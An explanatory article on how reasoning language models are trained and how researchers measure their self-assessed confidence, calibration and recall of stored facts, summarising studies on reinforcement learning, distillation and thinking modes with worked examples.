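# How reasoning language models judge what they know

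## What is a reasoning model, and how can its self-knowledge be measured?

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out a long stretch of working before it gives an answer. OpenAI introduced an early one, o1-preview, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 four months later. Reasoning models do better than earlier language models on mathematics, logic and programming, but they still make mistakes, and a wrong answer after several pages of working looks much like a right one. Users therefore want some sign of how far to trust an answer. The model might attach a probability to it, decline to answer (abstention), or warn in advance that the task is too hard. These are all self-assessments, meaning judgements by a model of whether it knows an answer or can do a task, and researchers can check them against the model's actual performance.

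"Knows" refers here to behaviour and to signals that researchers can measure. A model knows a fact if it reliably gives the right answer, and it has some knowledge of its own knowledge if it is more confident on the questions it gets right than on those it gets wrong. None of this implies conscious awareness. Psychologists call the monitoring and control of one's own thinking metacognition. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) surveys attempts to find it in language models and reports no agreed definition. The survey also records the view that these models have no real metacognition and only reproduce patterns from their training text, but the measurements are the same whether or not that view is right.

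### From predicting text to following requests

Every reasoning model starts as a base model, a language model trained only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next token, and training adjusts its weights to make the actual next token more probable. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes training on about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages. The facts a model can then produce from its weights, without search or documents, are its parametric knowledge.

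A "base" model may already have seen reasoning in its training data. The Qwen team used about 5 trillion of those tokens for a stage rich in science, code and worked reasoning, some of it synthetic. DeepSeek used ordinary web pages and e-books, but found that some pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

A base model continues text, which is different from helping someone. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that made OpenAI's GPT-3 much more helpful. Contractors first wrote example answers to requests, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked alternative outputs, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model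 scored highly. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, the new models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

This stage produces an instruction-tuned model. Its reward measures what people like to read, and people may like a confident answer whether or not the confidence is justified. Ouyang and colleagues noted that their models still invented facts and sometimes hedged at length over simple questions, which are opposite failures of self-assessment.

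### Writing the working first

In 2022, the way to get a language model to reason was to show it worked examples. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight solved problems, with the steps written out, before each new question. One question was about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they included the steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and got it right. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the method more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models. Models well below 100 billion parameters gained nothing, and wrote fluent steps that made no sense.

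To test why chain-of-thought prompting helped, Wei and colleagues tried substitutes for the reasoning steps on LaMDA 137B and PaLM 540B. Replacing the steps with a row of dots, which gives the model extra computation but no content, left accuracy about the same as without them. So did moving the steps after the answer. This second result bears on self-knowledge because it is evidence against the idea that the examples merely help the model recall what it learned in training. The steps have to come before the answer, so that the answer can depend on them. However, these were prompted models from 2022, with no training in long reasoning.

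### Rewarding answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning turned the prompting trick into a trained habit. DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives an unusually full account. The team began with a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and skipped the usual stage of imitating human answers. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts. A program rewarded an attempt for a correct final answer, which it could check against a key or by running code on test cases, and for putting the working between the right markers. The algorithm then compared each attempt's reward $r_i$ with those of the whole group:

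$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more probable and those with a negative $A_i$ less so. Ignoring the reward for format, suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The mean reward is then 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, their rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from the question.

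This run produced a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. As training went on, its written reasoning grew longer. Without being shown how, it also began to go back over its steps, and its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased.

The accuracy reward depends only on the final answer. A wrong answer receives no reward, whether or not the model expresses doubt, and "I don't know" receives none either. Any skill at self-assessment a model has after such training must have come from pre-training, from some later stage, or as a side effect of learning to solve problems.

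DeepSeek-R1-Zero's text was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The team first trained DeepSeek-R1 on a few thousand readable examples, then used reinforcement learning, then fine-tuned it on a mixture of reasoning and ordinary writing, and finally ran a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. A finished reasoning model has therefore usually had instruction tuning as well as reasoning training, and how it talks about its own certainty could come from either.

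Many of the reasoning models that researchers study were trained by distillation rather than this reinforcement learning. In distillation, a smaller student model imitates a stronger model's output. The survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen2.5-based students on about 800,000 samples curated with R1, and found that this worked better than its attempts at reinforcement learning on small models directly. When R1 writes "maybe", the word may reflect something about R1's own knowledge. A student that copies the word has different knowledge, so it could write "maybe" in places that don't match its own uncertainty.

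The text that a reasoning model generates before its answer is its reasoning trace, and the generating of it is what researchers call thinking.

### One set of weights, two modes

If a reasoning model judges itself better than an instruction-tuned one does, the thinking might be responsible, but so might different data, a different base model or a different final round of training. A hybrid model lets users switch thinking on or off without changing the weights, which rules out most of these alternatives.

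The Qwen team built Qwen3 this way in 2025. After the reinforcement learning, the team fine-tuned the model on a mixture of examples, some with full traces and some with an empty thinking block, with a flag in each request marking which kind it was. A developer can then suppress thinking by inserting the empty block. Users can also set a limit on the trace's length, at which the software cuts it off and inserts a sentence telling the model to answer now. The model could answer from an unfinished trace even though the team had not trained it to. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the largest Qwen3 model scored 71.1% with thinking and 62.9% without. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, switched thinking on and off in Qwen3-32B to compare the confidence it states in each mode.

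Comparing a model with thinking on and off is an imperfect experiment, because the model often still reasons when thinking is off. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used another model to inspect what Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters wrote with thinking disabled. It classified 92% to 100% of the answers as still containing reasoning, now in the visible reply. The team also trained separate versions of one base model, Qwen2.5-7B. The version trained only on short answers scored 53% on the MATH500 benchmark and used 430 tokens per answer. The hybrid version, with thinking off, scored 77% and used 2,971. A comparison between modes therefore often compares long reasoning with shorter reasoning, so if thinking does affect self-assessment, the comparison will tend to understate the effect.

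Turning thinking on can raise or lower a model's accuracy. *DART* (2026), which tests a method for deciding when to think, reports that thinking raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on olympiad problems from 49.8% to 71.5% but lowered Qwen3-32B's from 79.9% to 72.6% on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. When researchers find that confidence changes between modes, they therefore also have to check how accuracy changes.

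Developers have gone back and forth on hybrid thinking. In July 2025 the Qwen team announced that it would stop using it and train separate models to improve quality, VentureBeat reported. Yet *HRBench* (2026), a benchmark of strategies for switching between modes, runs on Qwen3.5 and Seed-OSS, both of which have an adjustable thinking budget. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) describes a workaround for models without a switch, which is to fill the thinking block in advance with the line "Okay, I think I have finished thinking" so that the model goes straight to its solution.

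### Ways to read confidence

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. The probability or phrase the model writes in reply is its stated confidence. Yoon and colleagues had models choose among ten classes, from "almost no chance" (0 to 0.1) to "almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). This method is inexpensive and works with closed commercial models, but the result depends on the wording of the request. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that most benchmarks use a single wording, which leaves untested the assumption that another would give the same result. The scale also matters. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment in which over 75% of the answers on a scale of 0 to 100 fell on just three values, while a scale of 0 to 20 gave more informative ratings.

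To measure sampling confidence, a researcher asks a model the same question many times, with some randomness in the generation, and takes the share of answers that agree in meaning with the most common one. If 14 answers out of 20 agree, the sampling confidence is 0.7. The measure does not use what the model writes about itself. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) notes that the method takes about ten times as much computation and that it scores the question, while a user wants a score for the particular trace in front of them. The extra computation is especially large for reasoning models. Wang and colleagues measured an average of 11,394 tokens per AIME problem for Qwen3-8B, so 16 samples of one problem would take about 180,000 tokens. Agreement can also be misleading, because a model with a firm misconception will repeat it every time.

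A third approach is to examine the model's internal computations. As a model generates text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations or hidden states, and uses them to calculate the probability of each possible next token. Researchers can read these probabilities directly, or they can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the activations whether the answer is right. Both methods require access that companies often withhold. A successful probe shows only that the activations contain information about whether the answer is right. The probe learned to find that information from examples labelled by a researcher, and the model itself may not use it.

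These readings can disagree badly. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) summarises tests on instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, which stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. Probes of the models' activations on the same questions separated right answers from wrong ones moderately well, so the activations held some information about correctness that the stated confidence hardly showed. A claim about a model's self-knowledge is therefore of little use unless we know which reading it is based on. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compares the readings on the same 1,000 questions per language, and it treats a stated percentage and a hedging phrase as separate signals.

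### Before, during and after thinking

It also matters when confidence is measured. In-advance confidence is measured before the model attempts the question, and after-the-fact confidence once it has an answer. Researchers at Anthropic made this distinction in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They had a model propose an answer and then give the probability that it was true, which they called P(True). Separately, they trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, without seeing a proposed answer. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) sorts the methods that start from an answer into internal probing, stated confidence and sampling, so how confidence is measured is largely independent of when.

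If a researcher asks a reasoning model for a forecast and leaves thinking on, the model may solve the problem in its trace before it answers, so the forecast is not made in advance. To get a forecast made in advance, the researcher must turn thinking off, forbid the model from attempting the task, or probe its activations before the first token of the trace.

Confidence can also be measured partway through a long trace. Yoon and colleagues cut the trace of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B at successive points, forced the thinking block closed and made the model give its answer and confidence. On one history question, the model gave the correct answer, "Cleisthenes", at every point, but its confidence changed. It rose when a supporting detail appeared in the trace, fell when Pericles came up, and recovered after the model ruled him out.

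### Scoring confidence against the facts

Two properties matter, and a model can have either without the other. Calibration is agreement between confidence and the frequency of being right: of all the answers given at 0.8, about 80% should be correct. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, write perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Discrimination is the power of confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones.

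The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between average accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and weights the gap by the bin's share of the answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

A calibration error of zero is perfect. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, bin by bin. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) traces the diagram to DeGroot and Fienberg in 1983.

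The Brier score needs no bins. With $c_i$ for the confidence in answer $i$, and $y_i$ equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong,

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and both calibration and discrimination affect it. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback has no such rule in its objective, and Mei and colleagues say this is why it leaves token probabilities poorly calibrated.

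AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. For $n_R$ right answers and $n_W$ wrong ones,

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_R\,n_W}\sum_{i\,\in\,\mathrm{right}}\;\sum_{j\,\in\,\mathrm{wrong}}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j]\Bigr)$$

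A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is what confidence assigned at random would get on average.

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives confidence 0.9 on six and gets five right, and 0.6 on the other four and gets two right. Accuracy is 0.833 in the upper bin, a gap of 0.067 from the stated confidence, and 0.5 in the lower bin, a gap of 0.1. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the questions gives ECE = 0.6 × 0.067 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.08. For the Brier score, the five right answers at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each and the wrong one 0.81, while the two right answers at 0.6 contribute 0.16 each and the two wrong ones 0.36 each. The total is 1.90, and dividing by ten questions gives 0.19. For AUROC, the seven right and three wrong answers make 21 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 10 pairs, the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2, and 9 are ties. Ties count as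 half, so AUROC is (10 + 4.5) / 21, or about 0.69.

A model that gives 0.6 on every question and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated. But it cannot discriminate at all, because every answer gets the same number, so a user can't tell which answers to double-check. Another model, also right 60% of the time, might give 0.99 whenever it is right and 0.95 whenever it is wrong. That model discriminates perfectly but is poorly calibrated.

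| Model | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-question example | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| Always 0.6, right 60% of the time | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 when right, 0.95 when wrong | 0.39 | 0.36 | 1 |

The last model scores very badly on two of the three measures, but it is the easiest to fix. Anyone who has seen its record can read 0.99 as "right" and 0.95 as "wrong". A fixed rescaling like this changes calibration without changing the order of the answers, so it can correct a badly calibrated model that discriminates well, but it can't improve the model that always gives 0.6.

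Each measure can mislead. ECE depends on how the confidence values are binned. With ten equal bins, 0.95 and 0.99 fall in the same bin, and the last model's ECE drops from 0.39 to 0.37. ECE depends far more on how hard the test is. A model that always states 0.95 has an ECE of 0.05 on a test where it gets 90% right, and 0.55 on one where it gets 40% right. AUROC can also overstate a model's self-knowledge. Yoon and colleagues found a few cases where an instruction-tuned model beat its reasoning counterpart, and traced them to the multiple-choice format. When the model's own result was missing from the options, it picked the nearest one and lowered its confidence from 95% to 85%. Those two values were enough for a good AUROC, even though the hint that its answer might be wrong came from the options.

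AUROC also mixes the quality of a model's confidence with its ability at the task. Psychologists have a measure, the M-ratio, that tries to divide out that ability, and Liu and colleagues cite a study in which it ranked a set of models in the reverse order to AUROC. The M-ratio does not yet extend easily to open-ended answers, so most of the work on reasoning models uses ECE, the Brier score and AUROC. Comparing models on tasks where their accuracy is about equal partly solves the problem. Yoon and colleagues included trivia questions for this purpose, because thinking does little for accuracy on them, so a difference in confidence is harder to attribute to one model being better at the task.

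## What does reasoning add to what the base model already has?

A reasoning model may get a question wrong when it answers immediately but right after a page of working. To judge accurately whether it can answer, it therefore has to take into account how much thinking it will do. Reinforcement learning may produce this extra ability by teaching the model new ways to reason, or it may only make the model use what it learned in pre-training more often. Researchers have debated this mostly in the context of mathematics. Other experiments have found that thinking also helps models answer questions about simple facts, which seem to require no reasoning.

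### Steering a base model into reasoning

If a base model already has the parts of good reasoning, it should be possible to get good reasoning out of it without changing its weights. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* with nine pairs of models, each a base model and a reasoning model trained from it.

To list the parts, they first averaged each reasoning model's activations over each sentence of its traces. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages, a small network that learns to describe each set of activations using a few entries from a dictionary. These dictionaries are usually very large, but this team settled on 5 to 15 entries, so each entry had to cover a broad type of step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. When they retrained one autoencoder from different random starting points,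 93% of its entries matched from run to run.

To make the base model produce each type of step, the team next used steering vectors, which are lists of numbers added to a model's activations while it writes to push it towards some behaviour. They ran the reasoning model's text through the base model and marked the places where the two models would have produced different next tokens. They used the autoencoder to label each of these places with a type of step. They then adjusted one vector per type until adding it made the base model more likely to produce the reasoning model's token, and trained a small extra network to set how strongly the vectors were applied.

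The finished system runs both models side by side. (The paper calls it a hybrid, but it has nothing to do with hybrid models that have a thinking switch.) The base model writes the text. Wherever the reasoning model would choose a different token, the autoencoder reads the reasoning model's activations and picks a type of step, and the system adds the matching vector to the base model. The base model supplies the steps, and the reasoning model decides when to take them. The team measured how much of the gap in accuracy this closed:

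$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{steered base model} - \text{base model}}{\text{reasoning model} - \text{base model}}$$

On the MATH500 benchmark, for example, Qwen2.5-32B scored 61.1% by itself and 81.8% with steering. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, trained from it by reinforcement learning, scored 95.8%. Steering recovered 20.7 of the 34.7 points between the two models, or 60%.

| Reasoning model | Training | Recovery on GSM8K | Recovery on MATH500 |
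|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 83% | 95% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | Reinforcement learning | 88% | 50% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 94% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 32% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 29% | 14% |

Across three mathematics benchmarks, recovery averaged 76% for the four models trained purely by reinforcement learning and about 10% for the four distilled ones. In the reinforcement-learning pairs, the system steered 5% to 12% of tokens. When the team picked the type of step at random, recovery in two of these pairs fell from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. Steering with random vectors made the base model perform worse than no steering. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already has, while distillation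 gives it steps its base model lacks.

The title slightly overstates the results. On MATH500, steering left about half of the gap unexplained for the 7B model and 40% for the 32B model. The base model also depended heavily on the reasoning model, which ran the whole time and determined every point of intervention. The team acknowledges that the poor result for distilled models could mean that the search for vectors failed.

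Learning when to go back and check a step is also significant, because the model needs some sign that the step may be wrong. Reinforcement learning may therefore have taught these models to monitor their own work to some extent as a side effect, but the experiment did not test this.

### New abilities or better odds?

Researchers call reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", or RLVR. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether it lets a model solve problems that were previously out of reach. Average accuracy can't answer this, because it also goes up when a model becomes more reliable on problems it could already solve now and then. They used pass@k instead, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If the model solves a problem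 with probability $p$ on each attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

and a benchmark's score is the average over its problems. Suppose a base model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, and that after training the figures are 90% and 0%. Pass@1 has risen from 6% to 45%. But given 256 attempts, the base model will almost certainly solve both problems and the trained model will solve only one, so pass@256 has fallen from over 99% to 50%.

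Yue and colleagues found this pattern on every mathematics benchmark they tried, using Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and LLaMA-3.1-8B. They found similar results with other models on programming and on problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at $k=128$. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily.

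They also tested whether the base model could have written the trained model's solutions itself. The test uses perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a model finds a text. If the text has $T$ tokens, and $p_t$ is the probability that the model gives to token number $t$ after reading the problem and all the earlier tokens, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \bigl(p_1\, p_2 \cdots p_T\bigr)^{-1/T}$$

The base model might well have written the trained model's solutions itself, since its perplexity on them was about as low as on its own most typical solutions. However, the test covered only two problems, with 16 solutions from each model.

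By contrast, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was distilled from R1's traces, stayed well above its base model along the whole curve. The steering experiments found the same difference between reinforcement learning and distillation. The two kinds of experiment have little in common, so their agreement makes both results more believable.

One objection is that a large $k$ rewards guessing. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues anticipated this and read solutions by hand. Among the AIME problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time, they found at least one sound solution for five out of six. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct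 Reasoning in Base LLMs*, checked far more solutions, using an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model as the judge, and counted an attempt only if both its answer and its reasoning were right. By this measure DAPO-Qwen-32B, a model trained by reinforcement learning, stayed ahead of its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME up to 1,024 attempts. The advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks, which the base model could solve within a few tries, and there was none on Minerva. The two teams' AIME results are hard to reconcile, and both have weaknesses. Yue and colleagues read only a handful of problems, while the judge used by Wen, Liu and colleagues sometimes gave inconsistent verdicts, so they had to collect several for each solution.

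Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for right answers can improve the reasoning behind them. Let $p_c$ be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, $\alpha$ the probability that sound reasoning leads to a right answer, and $\beta$ the probability that unsound reasoning does. The training algorithm scores each attempt against the others in its group. In a large group where the rewards have standard deviation $\sigma$, the average scores are

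$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{sound}] = \frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{unsound}] = \frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

If 20% of attempts are sound, and sound attempts reach the right answer 90% of the time while unsound ones do so 10% of the time, sound attempts score about +1.46 on average and unsound ones about −0.36. Training will make sound reasoning more common as long as sound attempts are right more often than unsound ones ($\alpha > \beta$) and the base model produces some sound attempts to begin with. This argument shows how reinforcement learning improves the odds of good reasoning, which Yue's team accepts, but it doesn't cover solutions that the base model never produces.

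Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute the fall in pass@256 to continued training on problems the model can already solve. The model makes eight attempts at each training problem. If just one is right, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and pass@256 is then $1-(7/8)^{256}$, which is 1 to fourteen decimal places. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it further concentrates the model's output on the solutions it already favours, and rarer solutions to other problems can disappear. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through the data. Over the last 15 passes, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while average pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

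If this is right, the total could fall even while the model learns to solve new problems. Chen and colleagues found that ordinary training made some problems solvable that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, though a larger number stopped being solvable. Some of this change must be chance, since a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts will fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time. Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts provides stronger evidence. The model had no right answers to imitate, so the training could only push it away from its wrong ones, yet pass@256 still rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. The gains from the team's full method are modest. On the 2025 AIME, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, which is three more problems out of 30, and on two larger benchmarks it was level with the base model's.

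Combining reinforcement learning with a few worked solutions from a teacher makes more difference than reinforcement learning alone. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average across five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In each round, their own method finds problems that the model solves rarely or never in 256 attempts, fine-tunes the model on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of them, and then applies reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than for the starting models. Training on the worked solutions is a small amount of distillation, so this result doesn't show what reinforcement learning can do by itself.

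Other work suggests when reasoning training does add something. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model for much longer than usual and report that it succeeded on tasks where the base model failed however many attempts it had. How much the model's abilities expanded depended on the length of training and how good the base model already was at the task. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes controlled experiments in which pass@128 rose by up to 42% when the training problems were slightly harder than anything in pre-training. There was no such gain when pre-training had already covered the problems, or when they were much too hard.

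The two sides may disagree more about wording than about findings. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning makes the model better at small steps it can already do, which lets it complete long chains of them that it could not complete before. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will complete the whole solution about once in a million attempts, too rarely for any realistic pass@k test to detect. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model will solve the problem 12% of the time, which is in practice a new ability even though the model could already do each step.

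Studies of model internals are just as divided. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were absent early in training and clearly present by the end, along with many that training only strengthened. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning changes a model's outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. If this finding holds more widely, a trained model makes fewer mistakes but is no better at internally representing the ones it still makes.

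The 2026 survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* calls the dispute unresolved. The evidence so far suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to solve problems the base model could already sometimes solve. It can also enable the model to solve new problems when training concentrates on those slightly too hard for the base model. These experiments used open models of at most 32 billion parameters, and the training of the largest 2026 models could work differently.

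Better odds still affect confidence, because a model that concentrates its output on fewer solutions will tend to have higher sampling confidence on all sorts of problems, including those where its most common answer is wrong.

### Facts a model has stored but can't recall

Thinking can make a model more accurate on trivia questions, even though their answers have to be recalled rather than worked out. Yoon and colleagues chose trivia for one comparison in the previous section because thinking does little for accuracy on it, but the effect varies by model. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested three open models on the TriviaQA benchmark with normal thinking and with an empty thinking block. Thinking raised accuracy from 45.2% to 60.1% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 41.4% to 55.1% for Olmo-3-7B-Think, but only from 11.8% to 12.7% for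 R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B.

For thinking to help, the fact must in some sense be in the model already. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) set out to separate facts a model never stored from facts it stored but fails to recall. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each. One fact is that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. A direct question gives the item that comes first in the source text and asks for the later one (where did Oasis play their first gig?), while a reverse question gives the later item and asks for the first (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?).

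The model answers every question eight times. A question's grade $g(q)$ is the share of right answers among those that the grader, another language model, could mark as right or wrong. A fact $f$ counts as encoded if the model can reproduce it in a setting like the one where it probably first met it. There are two such tests, $\mathcal{E}_f$. In one, the model sees the Wikipedia text up to the missing name and has to continue. In the other, it sees the same text with a question in place of the last sentence. Thinking is off for both, to keep the model from working out the answer. A fact counts as known if the model can also answer four ordinary questions about it, $Q_f$, two direct and two reverse, with different wordings:

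$$\text{encoded: } \exists\, q \in \mathcal{E}_f,\ g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{known: } \forall\, q \in Q_f,\ g(q) > 0.5$$

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either encoding test, but it counts as known only if the model answers all four questions correctly. The team asks those four questions with thinking off and again with thinking on, then sorts each fact into one of five profiles.

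| Profile | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models: versions of Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and Google's open Gemma 3 models. The strongest, such as Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Yet they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts without thinking, and 11% to 12% even with it. Most of their errors with thinking were therefore about facts they had encoded. Small models encoded fewer facts. Gemma 3 failed to encode 85% of the facts with 1 billion parameters, and still failed to encode 23% with 27 billion.

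Models had more trouble recalling facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages and facts tested with reversed questions. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. Without thinking, it could recall 84.6% of the encoded popular facts but only 63.3% of the encoded rare ones. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the questions were direct and 74% when they were reversed. The disadvantage of reversed questions vanished in a multiple-choice test, so the models could recognise the right answer even when they failed to produce it. The paper compares this to the feeling of knowing in people, who can often predict that they will recognise an answer they can't bring to mind.

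Part of the gap between "encoded" and "known" comes from the definitions. A model that passed each question with probability 0.9, independently of the others, would encode 99% of facts, because that takes one pass out of two, but know only 66%, because that takes four out of four. The figures for the strongest models are close to these. Real answers about the same fact are not independent, and GPT-5 failed on 17% of encoded facts with direct questions alone, so recall failures do occur. But saying that a third of facts are inaccessible would overstate the result, since failing one of the four questions is enough for a fact not to count as known. The encoding tests also provide over 100 words of context on average, some of which may help the model guess. Wikipedia is probably in every model's training data, so the share of encoded facts would be lower for more obscure sources.

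Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. It raised Gemini-3-Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones, and it cut GPT-5's disadvantage on reversed questions from 9 points to 2. Models built for thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but did not know directly, compared with no more than 20% of the facts that failed the encoding tests. This difference suggests that thinking mostly brings back what the model has stored, since the encoding tests should matter less if it worked mainly by deduction or educated guessing. Models also gave the right answer more consistently with thinking on, which is the opposite of what would happen if thinking simply made answers more varied, so that one of them was more likely to be right by luck.

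In the strongest models, 10% to 20% of the facts were available only through thinking. What a model knows therefore depends on how much it thinks, which makes it harder for the model to judge its knowledge early. This also creates a practical choice about when to spend extra computation on thinking.

### Why would thinking help with a simple fact?

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, ran experiments to find out what the extra text does. They compared hybrid models with thinking on and off, using two sets of 1,000 questions. SimpleQA-Verified has difficult factual questions, and EntityQuestions has questions built from fixed templates.

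They first measured pass@k with up to 100 attempts per question. Thinking raised the score at every $k$ for Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B. The gain was often larger at high $k$, and in some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, the score nearly doubled. Thinking therefore produced right answers that 100 attempts without it seldom or never reached. This is consistent with the findings of Yue's team, who compared a base model with a trained one while both wrote out their reasoning, whereas this experiment compared the same trained model with and without thinking.

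Thinking probably doesn't help on SimpleQA-Verified mainly by breaking complicated questions into parts. Of the 1,000 questions, 903 need only a single fact, and thinking helped no more on the more complex ones, though there were too few of them for a firm conclusion.

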